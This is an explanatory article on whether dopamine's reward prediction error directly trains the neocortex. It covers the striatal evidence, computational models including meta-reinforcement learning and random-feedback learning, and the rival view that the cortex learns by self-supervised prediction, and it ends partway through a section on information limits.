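# Does dopamine teach the cortex directly?

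## Dopamine, reward prediction errors and what a teaching signal is

Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that neurons release to influence other neurons. Since the 1990s, the leading account has been that the neurons releasing dopamine signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted. On this account, the error drives learning by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Most of the evidence comes from one part of the brain, the striatum. Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine changes synapses in the neocortex in the same way.

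### The parts of the brain involved

The neocortex (cortex from here on) is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It handles perception, planning and voluntary movement. The striatum lies beneath it and is the part of the basal ganglia that receives input. The basal ganglia are a group of deep nuclei that help select actions and thoughts. Most areas of the cortex send axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, to the striatum. The thalamus, near the centre of the brain, passes signals to the cortex, including some from the senses and some from the basal ganglia. The cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus therefore form a loop.

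Most dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Their axons run to the striatum, the cortex and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. The striatum receives by far the densest supply (Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020, *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*). The axons that run to the cortex, called the mesocortical projection, are sparse by comparison.

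Dopamine neurons fire slowly and steadily even when nothing of interest happens. This firing maintains a slowly changing background level of dopamine, called tonic dopamine. Phasic dopamine refers to the changes caused by bursts and pauses in firing that last a fraction of a second. The prediction-error account concerns phasic dopamine because an error signal about an event has to closely follow that event.

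### The recordings in monkeys

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. By then the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer changed the firing. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice would normally have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between to mark the time.

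Dopamine neurons stopped responding to juice once it was predicted. To explain this, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the firing tracks an error in the prediction of reward. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved this way. They responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, but did not burst in response to a puff of air to the hand or salt water. The signal therefore appeared to be a single number for how much better or worse than expected the outcome was, with no detail about what had happened.

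Psychologists already had reasons to think that learning depends on surprise. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome always followed it. This effect, called blocking, makes sense if animals learn only when their predictions fail.

### The error in numbers

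Schultz and colleagues took their formula from temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. It assigns a value to each state, meaning each situation the animal can be in. The value is the total reward the animal can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. The error at each step is then

error = reward now + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

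where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off in time. The attraction of the formula is that the learner need not wait for the end of a trial to find out whether its prediction was any good. It compares one prediction with the next.

In a simple example, a cue comes on in each trial and juice is due a little later. A drop of juice is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Trials begin at long, irregular intervals, so the value of waiting between them stays near 0. The value of the cue starts at 0, and after each trial it changes by a fifth of the error that occurred when the juice was due.

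| Trial | Value of the cue beforehand | Error when the cue comes on | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = +0.18 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = +0.8 |
| Late in training | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Late, juice omitted | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The same calculation produces the burst at the juice early in training, the burst at the cue later on, and the pause when the juice is missing. After the omission, the value of the cue falls to 0.8, so the animal expects a little less next time.

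This small example leaves out the length of the delay. To place the pause at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues divided the delay into many short steps, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might represent such steps, and later critics have focused on the assumption that it does.

### From an error to a changed synapse

An error can only produce lasting learning if it changes synapses. The usual proposal is a three-factor rule:

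weight change = learning rate × eligibility trace × error

The learning rate is a positive number that sets how big a step the synapse takes. The eligibility trace is a short-lived mark on a synapse that has recently been active. It forms when the neuron before the synapse and the neuron after it are active at about the same time, and then it fades. The error is the broadcast signal, the same for every synapse it reaches, and it can be positive or negative. (The name "three-factor" counts the activity before the synapse, the activity after it and the broadcast signal. The trace already combines the first two.)

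The trace links a cue to a reward that comes a second later, when the activity the cue evoked may be over. It also lets the same error signal change some synapses and not others. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, one synapse has a trace of 0.5 and its neighbour has a trace of 0. An error of +1 strengthens the first synapse by 0.05 and does not change the neighbour. An error of −1 weakens the first by the same amount.

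This rule has plausible physical counterparts in the striatum. Dopamine axons form synapses on striatal neurons, on the same tiny spines that receive input from the cortex. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), the rise in dopamine after an unexpected reward acts through D1 receptors to strengthen the inputs that were active just before. An earlier review, *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* (2014), describes how dopamine falls and the synapses weaken when an expected reward fails to arrive.

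### When dopamine counts as a teacher

Here, a teaching signal is a signal whose value determines the direction and size of synaptic changes. Schultz and colleagues recognized that a brain using the prediction error they described would have to deliver it to the areas that make the predictions, in a form that can control plasticity there. They also noted that if every cortical region receives the same error, each region has to cope with errors caused by other regions' inaccurate predictions. They suggested that local activity in the cortex might make nearby dopamine terminals more sensitive, which would direct the error to the right place. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, still described dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to both the striatum and the frontal cortex.

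Sending dopamine to the cortex is not enough to make it a teacher of the cortex, however. Four tests spell out what else has to be true:

1. Dopamine reaches the cortical synapses that are supposed to learn, in amounts that can affect them.
2. It carries an error there. It has to rise when events turn out better than predicted and fall when they turn out worse, and a signal that rises for anything startling would not do.
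3. It arrives while the eligibility trace lasts.
4. Learning in the cortex fails without it, or changes direction when the signal does.

The last test is the easiest to misread, because learning can fail without dopamine even if dopamine is not a teaching signal. Dopamine might be permissive, allowing or speeding learning without determining what the animal learns. In that case, a constant supply would work as well as a fluctuating one. Or dopamine might be modulatory, changing how neurons fire while it is present. If losing dopamine leaves an animal unable to hold a cue in mind, the animal will learn poorly about that cue even if all its cortical synapses can change without dopamine. Learning that reverses when the dopamine signal reverses is therefore stronger evidence of teaching than learning that stops when dopamine is gone.

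Researchers have directly manipulated dopamine neurons as a group to test whether they drive learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other groups briefly silenced the neurons and produced the effects of a negative prediction error. But these manipulations act on cells in the midbrain, whose axons run to both the cortex and the striatum. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, stimulated dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice and measured responses in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Results like Steinberg's therefore show that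 dopamine can drive learning, but they don't show where in the brain it does so.

### The dispute over what striatal dopamine encodes

Some researchers challenge the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, even in the striatum. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine activity and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal difference framework or abandon it.

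The most direct challenge to the standard account came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for that account was strongest, and ran eleven tests for which it and their own theory make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random times, one every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse. Under the standard account, it should have been largest at the very start, when the reward was unpredicted, and then shrunk a little as the mouse came to expect sugar in that place. In another test, the experimenters stopped the rewards that had followed a cue. The mice soon stopped licking in response to the cue, but it kept evoking dopamine long afterwards.

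Jeong and colleagues propose that animals learn backwards. When an animal receives a reward, it works out which earlier event precedes such rewards more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues concede that some unusual way of dividing time into states might rescue the standard model. The same laboratory later reported a result that the standard model does not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared mice that had 60 seconds between trials with mice that had 600. The first group needed about 94 trials to learn and the second about 9, so both took about the same total time.

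Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an established cue more when they come without a cue of their own than when a second cue precedes them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that conclusion premature because animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, and the dispute continues.

Coddington and colleagues keep something very like the three-factor rule but give dopamine a different role. Their thirsty mice heard a tone and then received sweetened water. A brief stimulation roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water. One group got the stimulation only on trials where the mouse had already licked in anticipation, the other only on trials where it had not. If dopamine were an error, or a plain reward for whatever came before, extra dopamine after licking should have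 encouraged licking. Instead, those mice licked less in anticipation than the other group. In the model that fits this result, dopamine sets the learning rate, and a separate performance error sets the direction of change. The performance error is based on how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with what it expected. Trials with early licking tend to have slightly negative performance errors, which extra dopamine magnifies. By the definitions above, that would make dopamine permissive. However, longer and stronger stimulation after licking increased licking, much as a value error would, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that drives dopamine neurons harder than a natural reward does.

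A third challenge keeps dopamine's teaching role but changes what it teaches. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or mostly low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as the standard account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, regardless of reward size. This response shrank as the mouse learned which way to go and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the familiar sound. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Stimulating dopamine release there did not affect the choice on the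 stimulated trial, but it gradually biased the mice towards the stimulated choice over a session. We would expect this pattern from a teaching signal, and it counts against a merely modulatory effect. An action prediction error only strengthens what the animal already does, so it cannot teach a task by itself, and in their model the reward prediction error has to start the right habit.

Dopamine can also signal errors that don't concern rewards or actions. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two striatal regions of rats also followed errors in predicting neutral cues. Dopamine signals also differ between striatal regions. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues could fit the signals in three of them with a temporal difference error, although one region lacked the dips for bad outcomes.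 Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found a match with reward prediction error in only two of the four regions they recorded. If dopamine signals vary this much within the striatum, a recording there cannot establish what dopamine carries to the cortex, so it has to be measured in the cortex.

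Researchers hold three views on whether dopamine teaches the cortex. The first is that dopamine trains the cortex directly, by changing cortical synapses according to an error. The second is that dopamine trains only the striatum, while the cortex learns mostly by self-supervised prediction. In this kind of learning, the cortex predicts its own upcoming or missing inputs and corrects its mistakes, without needing a reward. The third is that dopamine adjusts cortical activity from moment to moment without teaching the cortex anything. The second and third views are compatible, since dopamine could train only the striatum and also adjust activity in the cortex. Both conflict with the first view, because they deny that dopamine trains the cortex directly.

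## The view that dopamine trains the cortex directly

The case for this view starts from a gap in the standard account. Temporal difference learning attaches a value to each state, but it does not explain where the states come from. An animal gets a stream of sights, sounds and smells, and the same sight can call for different predictions depending on what came before it. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog whose owner keeps his car keys under the leash. When he picks up the leash, a walk may be coming, or he may only want his keys. The dog can predict well only if its brain keeps some record of what happened earlier.

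A state representation is the pattern of neural activity that sums up the situation. Models usually place it in the cortex, and place the learned values in the synapses from the cortex to the striatum. Suppose two equally common tones evoke the same cortical pattern, and juice always follows one of them and never the other. The striatum will settle on a value of about one half for both, however long the training lasts, because it receives the same input. Only a change in the representation can allow it to learn different values for the two tones. Dopamine is an obvious candidate for causing that change, because prediction errors that never go away are a sign that the representation lacks something relevant to reward, and dopamine axons reach the cortex as well as the striatum.

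### Slow training that produces a fast learner

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) came from a group led from the AI company DeepMind. It models the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, as a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another so that activity can outlast the input that caused it. At each step the network receives what the animal sees, its last action and its last reward, and it outputs an action and an estimate of value. Reward prediction errors, representing dopamine, slowly adjust the connection weights over thousands of related problems. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network new problems.

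In the simplest test, the network chose repeatedly between left and right. Each side gave a reward with a fixed probability, which was unknown to the network and changed from one problem to the next. With its weights frozen, the network still tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such choices. It therefore had to be learning through its activity. Each outcome changed the pattern of activity, which determined the next choice. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which a slow learning process that changes synapses produces a faster one that works through activity.

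The second process can differ greatly from the first. When the payoffs alternated between stable and changeable periods, the frozen network adjusted faster in the changeable ones, as people do. Its learning rate there was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. Wang and colleagues also simulated an experiment from the 1940s in which Harry Harlow gave monkeys a pair of unfamiliar objects for six trials, with food always hidden by the same object, and then moved on to a new pair. After long practice, the monkeys could tell which object to choose after one trial with a new pair. The network also learned to do this, although only 14 of 50 training runs achieved the best performance.

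In this model, dopamine trains the cortex over a long series of tasks, so its effect would be hard to see in a single experiment. The model also makes the evidence from stimulation harder to interpret. In one variant, Wang and colleagues fed the prediction error into the network as an ordinary input, as if dopamine carried information about recent rewards to cortical neurons. They then simulated an experiment in which blocking dopamine when rats got food from one lever made the rats choose that lever less. The network's choices shifted in the same way, even though its weights were still frozen. A change in behaviour after a dopamine manipulation is therefore weak evidence that dopamine has changed any synapse.

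Recordings support the idea that slow learning reshapes prefrontal activity. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed four rats as they learned that a feeding site ran low if they stayed near it and recovered once they moved to another patch. Early in training, prefrontal activity shifted in opposite directions after a reward and after a disappointment. Later, it shifted towards leaving the patch in both cases, as expected if the rats had learned the rule. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, found that this kind of slow learning in mice depends on synaptic plasticity in a prefrontal area. Neither study shows that dopamine is the signal that causes the change.

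The model also doesn't show which synapses dopamine trains. Wang and colleagues' "prefrontal network" includes the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect with the prefrontal cortex, and they train all of it as a single unit. They mention a prevalent account in which dopamine trains only the striatum, which then controls what enters the prefrontal cortex, but they leave reproducing their results under that account to future work. Someone who thinks that dopamine trains only the striatum could accept most of their findings.

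### The information missing at cortical synapses

The value-RNN of Hennig and colleagues ("RNN" stands for recurrent neural network) separates the parts more clearly. Its recurrent network corresponds to the cortex, and a single readout corresponds to the striatum:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity of the first cortical unit, w₁ is the strength of its connection to the striatum, and so on. The same temporal difference error trains the readout weights and the connections within the cortex.

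Hennig and colleagues tested 50-unit networks on a task from a mouse experiment, in which a reward came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour. When the reward always came, the dopamine response to it was smaller the later it arrived. When one trial in ten had no reward, the response was larger the later the reward arrived. Mice keeping track of probabilities would explain the difference. If a reward is certain, it becomes more likely to come in the next moment as the wait goes on, so a late reward is less surprising. If it may not come at all, a long wait suggests that no reward is coming, so a late reward is more surprising.

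The networks received only the odours and rewards, not the rules, and their errors came to show both patterns. Hennig and colleagues then tried to read the 25 relevant probabilities at each moment from the networks' activity. In the two versions, the activity accounted for 38 and 41 per cent of the variation in those probabilities before training, and 61 and 67 per cent after. So a single-number error can push a network towards a much richer description of its situation than the number itself contains. But the figures from before training are not small, and they also found that some untrained networks could estimate value accurately. A random network already contains many patterns of activity, and a trained readout can sometimes estimate value from them.

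The larger difficulty with the value-RNN as a theory of the brain is how it learns. It uses backpropagation through time, the standard method for training recurrent networks. This method adjusts a connection onto a cortical unit according to how a change in that unit's activity would alter the value estimate, which depends on the unit's readout weight. Suppose that one unit has a readout weight of +0.5 and another has −0.5. If the reward is larger than predicted, the value estimate should rise, so the inputs that excite the first unit should strengthen and those that excite the second should weaken. The correct direction therefore depends on the strength of a synapse in the striatum, but that information is not available at a synapse in the cortex. This is called the weight transport problem. Backpropagation through time also works backward through a sequence of events after it ends, and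 few neuroscientists think that the cortex can do this.

### Attention-gated learning

Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen proposed one way round the problem in 2005, under the name of attention-gated reinforcement learning. In their network, the output units compete and one of them wins, which determines the action. The winning unit then sends signals back through feedback connections to the units that helped it win. These signals mark which synapses may change. A broadcast prediction error, which dopamine could carry, then determines whether the marked synapses strengthen or weaken. In simplified form:

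weight change = learning rate × activity before × activity after × feedback from the chosen action × error

This rule adds a fourth factor, feedback, to the three-factor rule. The feedback supplies what the value-RNN was missing, as long as its connections match the forward connections in strength. The strengths can come to match if the same rule trains both sets of connections, because each pair then changes similarly. In classification tasks, Roelfsema and van Ooyen's network learned about as efficiently as networks that received the correct answer on every trial. They link the feedback to attention, which also enhances the activity of neurons relevant to a choice.

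The scheme suits choices made within the cortex, where areas that send axons forward usually receive some in return. It fits the value-RNN less well, because the striatum's output reaches the cortex only through other nuclei and the thalamus.

### Learning with random feedback

Another answer is to do without the missing information. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn well if its errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapt to them. They called this feedback alignment. However, their networks learned from correct answers, and each output unit had its own error. In *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025) asked whether feedback alignment would also work with a single reward prediction error that dopamine broadcasts to the cortex.

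Their model has between 5 and 40 cortical units, each standing for a small population of neurons, and one time step represents half a second. At every step the following happens:

1. Each cortical unit adds up its inputs from the other cortical units and from units that signal a cue or a reward. Its new activity is a number between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. The striatum computes the value as a weighted sum of the cortical activity, as in the value-RNN.
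3. The dopamine neurons compute the temporal difference error, with a discount factor of 0.8.
4. Each synapse from cortex to striatum changes by learning rate × error × activity of the cortical unit.
5. Each synapse within the cortex changes by learning rate × error × activity before × sensitivity × c.

In step 5, "activity before" means the sending unit's activity one time step earlier. The sensitivity is greatest when the receiving unit is in the middle of its range. At the end of the formula, Tsurumi and colleagues use c, a fixed random number for each unit, where backpropagation would use the receiving unit's readout weight, w. In a brain, c could be how strongly a neuron responds to dopamine, so everything in the formula would be available at the synapse.

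At first c often has the wrong sign. For example, the unit with a readout weight of −0.5 might have a c of +0.3. When the reward is larger than predicted, the rule strengthens the unit's active excitatory inputs, although they should weaken. This makes the unit more active at the same moment in the next trial. If the error is still positive and the unit's activity is now above zero, step 4 raises its readout weight. Over many trials the weight can rise past zero, after which strengthening those inputs is correct. When the error is negative, the inputs weaken and the unit becomes less active, but the readout weight still moves towards the sign of c. The striatum's weights thus come to fit the feedback, without the feedback adjusting to the striatum.

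This works only if the errors at a given moment keep the same sign from trial to trial and the cortical activity follows a similar course each time. Both conditions held in the simulations. The readout weights aligned with the feedback during training, meaning that the angle between them shrank. Networks with better alignment also predicted the reward better, but the correlation was only about 0.29, so alignment explains a small part of the difference in performance between runs.

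In the main task, a reward followed a cue after three steps, or 1.5 seconds. Tsurumi and colleagues compared a network trained with random feedback, one trained with feedback that used the true readout weights, and one whose cortical connections stayed fixed while the striatum learned. Both networks with trained cortical connections estimated value more accurately than the fixed one at every network size. The true weights worked somewhat better with 10 units or fewer, and random feedback worked somewhat better with 25 or more. All the networks were less accurate with longer delays. Training the cortical connections still helped when the delay was six steps, except in some of the smallest networks.

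The match with backpropagation is less impressive than it sounds, because the version that used the true weights was a reduced one. It tracked the influence of cortical connections over a single time step, whereas the original value-RNN traces errors back through a whole sequence. The comparison shows that random feedback does little harm to learning in a network limited to one time step, but not how much harm the limit itself does.

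Tsurumi and colleagues then made the model more realistic. They allowed only positive readout weights, because axons from the cortex excite striatal neurons, and they made the activity and the feedback positive too. These restrictions improved learning. If w and c are both positive for every unit, the feedback has the right sign from the start, so learning depends less on alignment. During training, w and c did not align any further. The restricted network also learned when irrelevant cues appeared at random, and a version that chose between actions could learn to prefer a large reward to a small one.

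### Several kinds of reward

An error signal that is a single number cannot distinguish food from water, even though their value to an animal depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. In *Mesocorticostriatal Reinforcement Learning of State Representation and Value*, Morita and Kumar (2026) extended the model to several dopamine channels. In the basic version, two cues predict two different rewards, and a separate dopamine unit responds to each reward. Each dopamine unit sends its own error through fixed random connections to 40 cortical units and 10 striatal units.

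The model needs two alignments. First, the connections from the striatum to the dopamine units have to match those running back, so that a striatal unit that receives mostly the food error also contributes mostly to the food prediction. Hunger can then raise background dopamine in the food channel and increase the value of food cues alone. Second, the path from the cortex through the striatum to the dopamine units has to match the dopamine feedback to the cortex. Both alignments developed, the striatal one quickly and the cortical one slowly. When Morita and Kumar stopped the cortical connections from learning, the cortical alignment did not develop and the network predicted the two rewards poorly.

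How well this succeeds depends on the measure. Morita and Kumar used the correlation between the two sets of connections, which rose for the cortical path. Tsurumi and colleagues had used the angle between them, which widened slightly even in networks that learned well. Morita and Kumar prefer the correlation because it reflects which connections are stronger than others, and the selective effect of hunger depends on that. Their argument is reasonable, but "alignment" therefore means something slightly different in the two papers.

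The model also depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cortex. Morita and Kumar normally started with cortical connections that were inhibitory on average (−0.2). When the starting average was slightly excitatory (+0.1), learning failed in 51 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the striatal alignment first moved in the wrong direction and recovered later.

The cause is activity that persists between trials. After food arrives, the food error strengthens the cortical input to the striatal units in the food channel. If the cortex then stays active, so do those units. When no reward is near, the errors tend to be slightly negative, since the value of the next moment counts for less than the value of the present one. Negative errors most weaken the connections of the most active units, which here are the connections from the food channel's striatal units to its own dopamine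 unit. The striatal units end up with stronger connections to the wrong dopamine unit, and hunger would increase the value of cues for water.

Morita and Kumar suggest that something similar could contribute to schizophrenia, which many researchers associate with too much cortical excitation. Their finding that random feedback works only in some networks is more relevant to whether dopamine trains the cortex. Even in the successful runs, the units were more persistently active than they think is realistic.

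### How far small models can carry the argument

The random-feedback models use a learning method that is plausible for the cortex, but they have learned only simple tasks. They have at most 40 cortical units and deal with one or two cues and rewards over a few seconds. Wang and colleagues trained a network to handle images, but they used 256 recurrent units, a conventional image-processing network and backpropagation through time, a method that the cortex probably cannot use.

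A defender can reply that the models are meant to show that a mechanism is possible, and that each unit stands for many neurons. That is fair, but two of Tsurumi and colleagues' results suggest that size is a real concern. Their random-feedback network improved up to 15 or 20 units and then levelled off, while the version that used the true weights got somewhat worse beyond that size. The original value-RNN, by contrast, had formed better representations as it grew to 50 units or more. Tsurumi and colleagues suggest that the version with the true weights may not have done the same because of its one-step learning rule or its simple units, and they propose units with a better memory. When they gave every unit the same c, which turns the rule into something close to the ordinary three-factor rule, performance was only somewhat worse. If a network can learn a task when every neuron gets identical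 feedback, the task hardly tests whether dopamine can guide different neurons in different directions. A large cortex learning many things at once would need such guidance, and critics argue that one broadcast number carries too little information to provide it.

Morita and Kumar also limit the view's scope by pointing out that many cortical regions receive little dopamine. They simulate such a region with a fixed representation, in which a set group of cortical units stands for each moment of each trial, and dopamine trains only the connections beyond the cortex. When the striatal connections were properly aligned, the model learned the values within 200 trials. If most of the cortex works this way, the direct view applies mainly to areas that receive more dopamine, such as the prefrontal cortex. But the modellers supplied the fixed representation, and a real cortex would have to acquire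 it some other way.

### What the models predict

All these models assume that dopamine in the cortex carries a reward prediction error and arrives in time to act on recent activity. Tsurumi and colleagues acknowledge that whether it carries such an error is still unclear.

Wang and colleagues predict that disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training should keep an animal from developing flexible, rule-based choices. They also predict that disabling the prefrontal cortex or the striatal regions it works with should stop such rules from influencing dopamine signals. Neither experiment would show whether the crucial synapses are in the cortex or the striatum, because the network they describe includes both.

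The random-feedback models predict that cortical neurons that respond strongly to dopamine also have a strong effect on the striatal neurons that represent value. In the unrestricted model, this match grows with learning, and in the more realistic one it is present from the start. Testing this would require finding connected pairs of neurons and measuring both responses, which Tsurumi and colleagues admit would be very demanding. Morita and Kumar suggest finding a cortical site that receives more dopamine for one reward than for others, then stimulating it repeatedly during training. The dopamine neurons that prefer that reward should respond more and more strongly, unless the site is kept persistently active.

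Tsurumi and colleagues also propose the simpler test of silencing the dopamine axons at one cortical site. Their model predicts that activity at that site will then lose its influence on the striatal neurons that represent value. A gradual loss over further training, with the striatum's own dopamine intact, would be hard to explain if dopamine trained only the striatum, but an immediate loss could mean only that the site's neurons fire differently without dopamine.

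## The view that the cortex learns by prediction and dopamine trains the striatum

Morita and Kumar had to supply their model's fixed representation themselves. According to the second view, a real cortex learns such representations through self-supervised prediction, and dopamine trains only the striatum, which learns the value of the situations and plans represented in the cortex.

In 1999, Kenji Doya proposed an early version of this division of labour, in which the brain's main learning structures learn from different kinds of signal. The cerebellum does supervised learning, using an error signal that shows how an output was wrong. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, with dopamine supplying the reward signal. The cortex does unsupervised learning, guided only by statistical patterns in its input. When someone learns to reach for a cup, for example, the cortex learns what cups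 look like, the basal ganglia learn that reaching for one is worthwhile, and the cerebellum corrects a reach that lands too far to the left. Doya allowed that chemicals such as dopamine might also regulate learning in the cortex.

Unsupervised learning is a broad category that includes simple Hebbian rules, which strengthen the connections between neurons that are active together. Current versions of the view are more specific and hold that the cortex learns from errors in predicting its inputs.

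### Learning from failed predictions

Self-supervised prediction needs no separate teacher because the next input shows whether the prediction was right. In its simplest form, the rule is

error = actual input − predicted input

weight change = learning rate × activity of the sending unit × error

Every input has its own error. For example, a dog's owner keeps his car keys under the leash. This time he picks up the leash only to get his keys. A unit in the dog's cortex that represents the leash being picked up becomes active at a level of 1, and its connections predict three sounds.

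| Sound | Predicted | Actual | Error | Weight change (learning rate 0.1) | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash clicking onto the collar | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Keys jingling | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.46 |
| Front door creaking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

One connection weakens, one strengthens and one stays the same, whether or not the dog wanted a walk. A reward prediction error for the same event would be a single negative number, with no information about which sound the dog had wrongly expected.

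*Deep Predictive Learning* (2017) calls such errors ubiquitous and "free", since the world supplies them at every moment. They could also solve the problem of the two tones, which the striatum cannot tell apart if they evoke the same cortical pattern. Tones that sound different produce different errors, so the cortex can learn separate patterns for them whether or not juice follows. The cortex can also learn to predict the taste of the juice, like any other input.

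The simple rule corrects only the connections that make the prediction directly. Units further back also contribute to the mistake, and artificial networks use backpropagation to correct them. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that the cortex must do something close to backpropagation, because no other method has trained such capable networks. O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who has worked on the problem since the 1990s, concludes that only one current theory is adequate, and he calls this conclusion deliberately provocative.

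In his theory, the cortex goes through a cycle of prediction and outcome about five times a second:

1. Many fairly weak inputs from layer 6 of the cortex reach the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected with the back of the cortex. Together they produce a pattern of activity there, which is the prediction.
2. About 100 milliseconds later, a few very strong inputs arrive from layer 5 of areas closer to the senses. They impose a new pattern, which is the outcome.
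3. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other.
4. Synapses in the cortex strengthen if activity rose between the two patterns and weaken if it fell.

The error exists only as a change in activity over time, so no neuron has to represent it. Connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so the change spreads. If the outcome raises one unit's activity from 0.4 to 1, the activity of a unit further back that exchanges signals with it might rise from 0.5 to 0.6. That smaller rise approximates the correction that backpropagation would calculate for the second unit.

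O'Reilly also suggests how a synapse might detect the change. Two enzymes that respond to calcium compete at the synapse, one strengthening it and the other weakening it. If the strengthening enzyme reacts faster, the synapse strengthens when activity is rising and weakens when activity is falling. Jang and colleagues tested this in 2026 by driving pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time. The synapse strengthened when both neurons went from 25 to 50 spikes a second halfway through, and weakened when they went from 50 to 25. It showed no net change when they stayed at 25 or at 50 throughout. A Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening at a constant 50, where the neurons were most active together.

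This is good evidence for the last step of the cycle. The earlier steps are less well supported, because the experimenters imposed both halves of the pattern and the pulvinar was not involved. The theory's timing has also changed since *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), which had outcomes arriving about every 100 milliseconds, twice as often as in the current version.

The main rival theory is predictive coding, in which some neurons do represent errors. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, describe a hierarchy in which each cortical area sends predictions to the area below and receives prediction errors back. These errors quickly revise the area's estimate of the outside world and slowly adjust its synapses so that it predicts better. Rao and colleagues cite recordings of neurons in visual and auditory cortex that seem to signal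 predictions or errors. O'Reilly replies that there is no significant evidence for the separate channels that such a system would need.

Which theory is right hardly matters for the question about dopamine, since both give the cortex a detailed error without any reward. The success of backpropagation, which O'Reilly uses as an argument, gives little reason to favor prediction over reward, because backpropagation works with any kind of error. Wang and colleagues and Hennig and colleagues used it with errors about reward. The case for prediction therefore needs other support, usually the amount of information that each kind of error carries.

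### How much a single number can teach

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, has made the point with a rough estimate. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years, which is an underestimate). That means about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life. Hinton concluded that only sensory input provides enough information to constrain so many.

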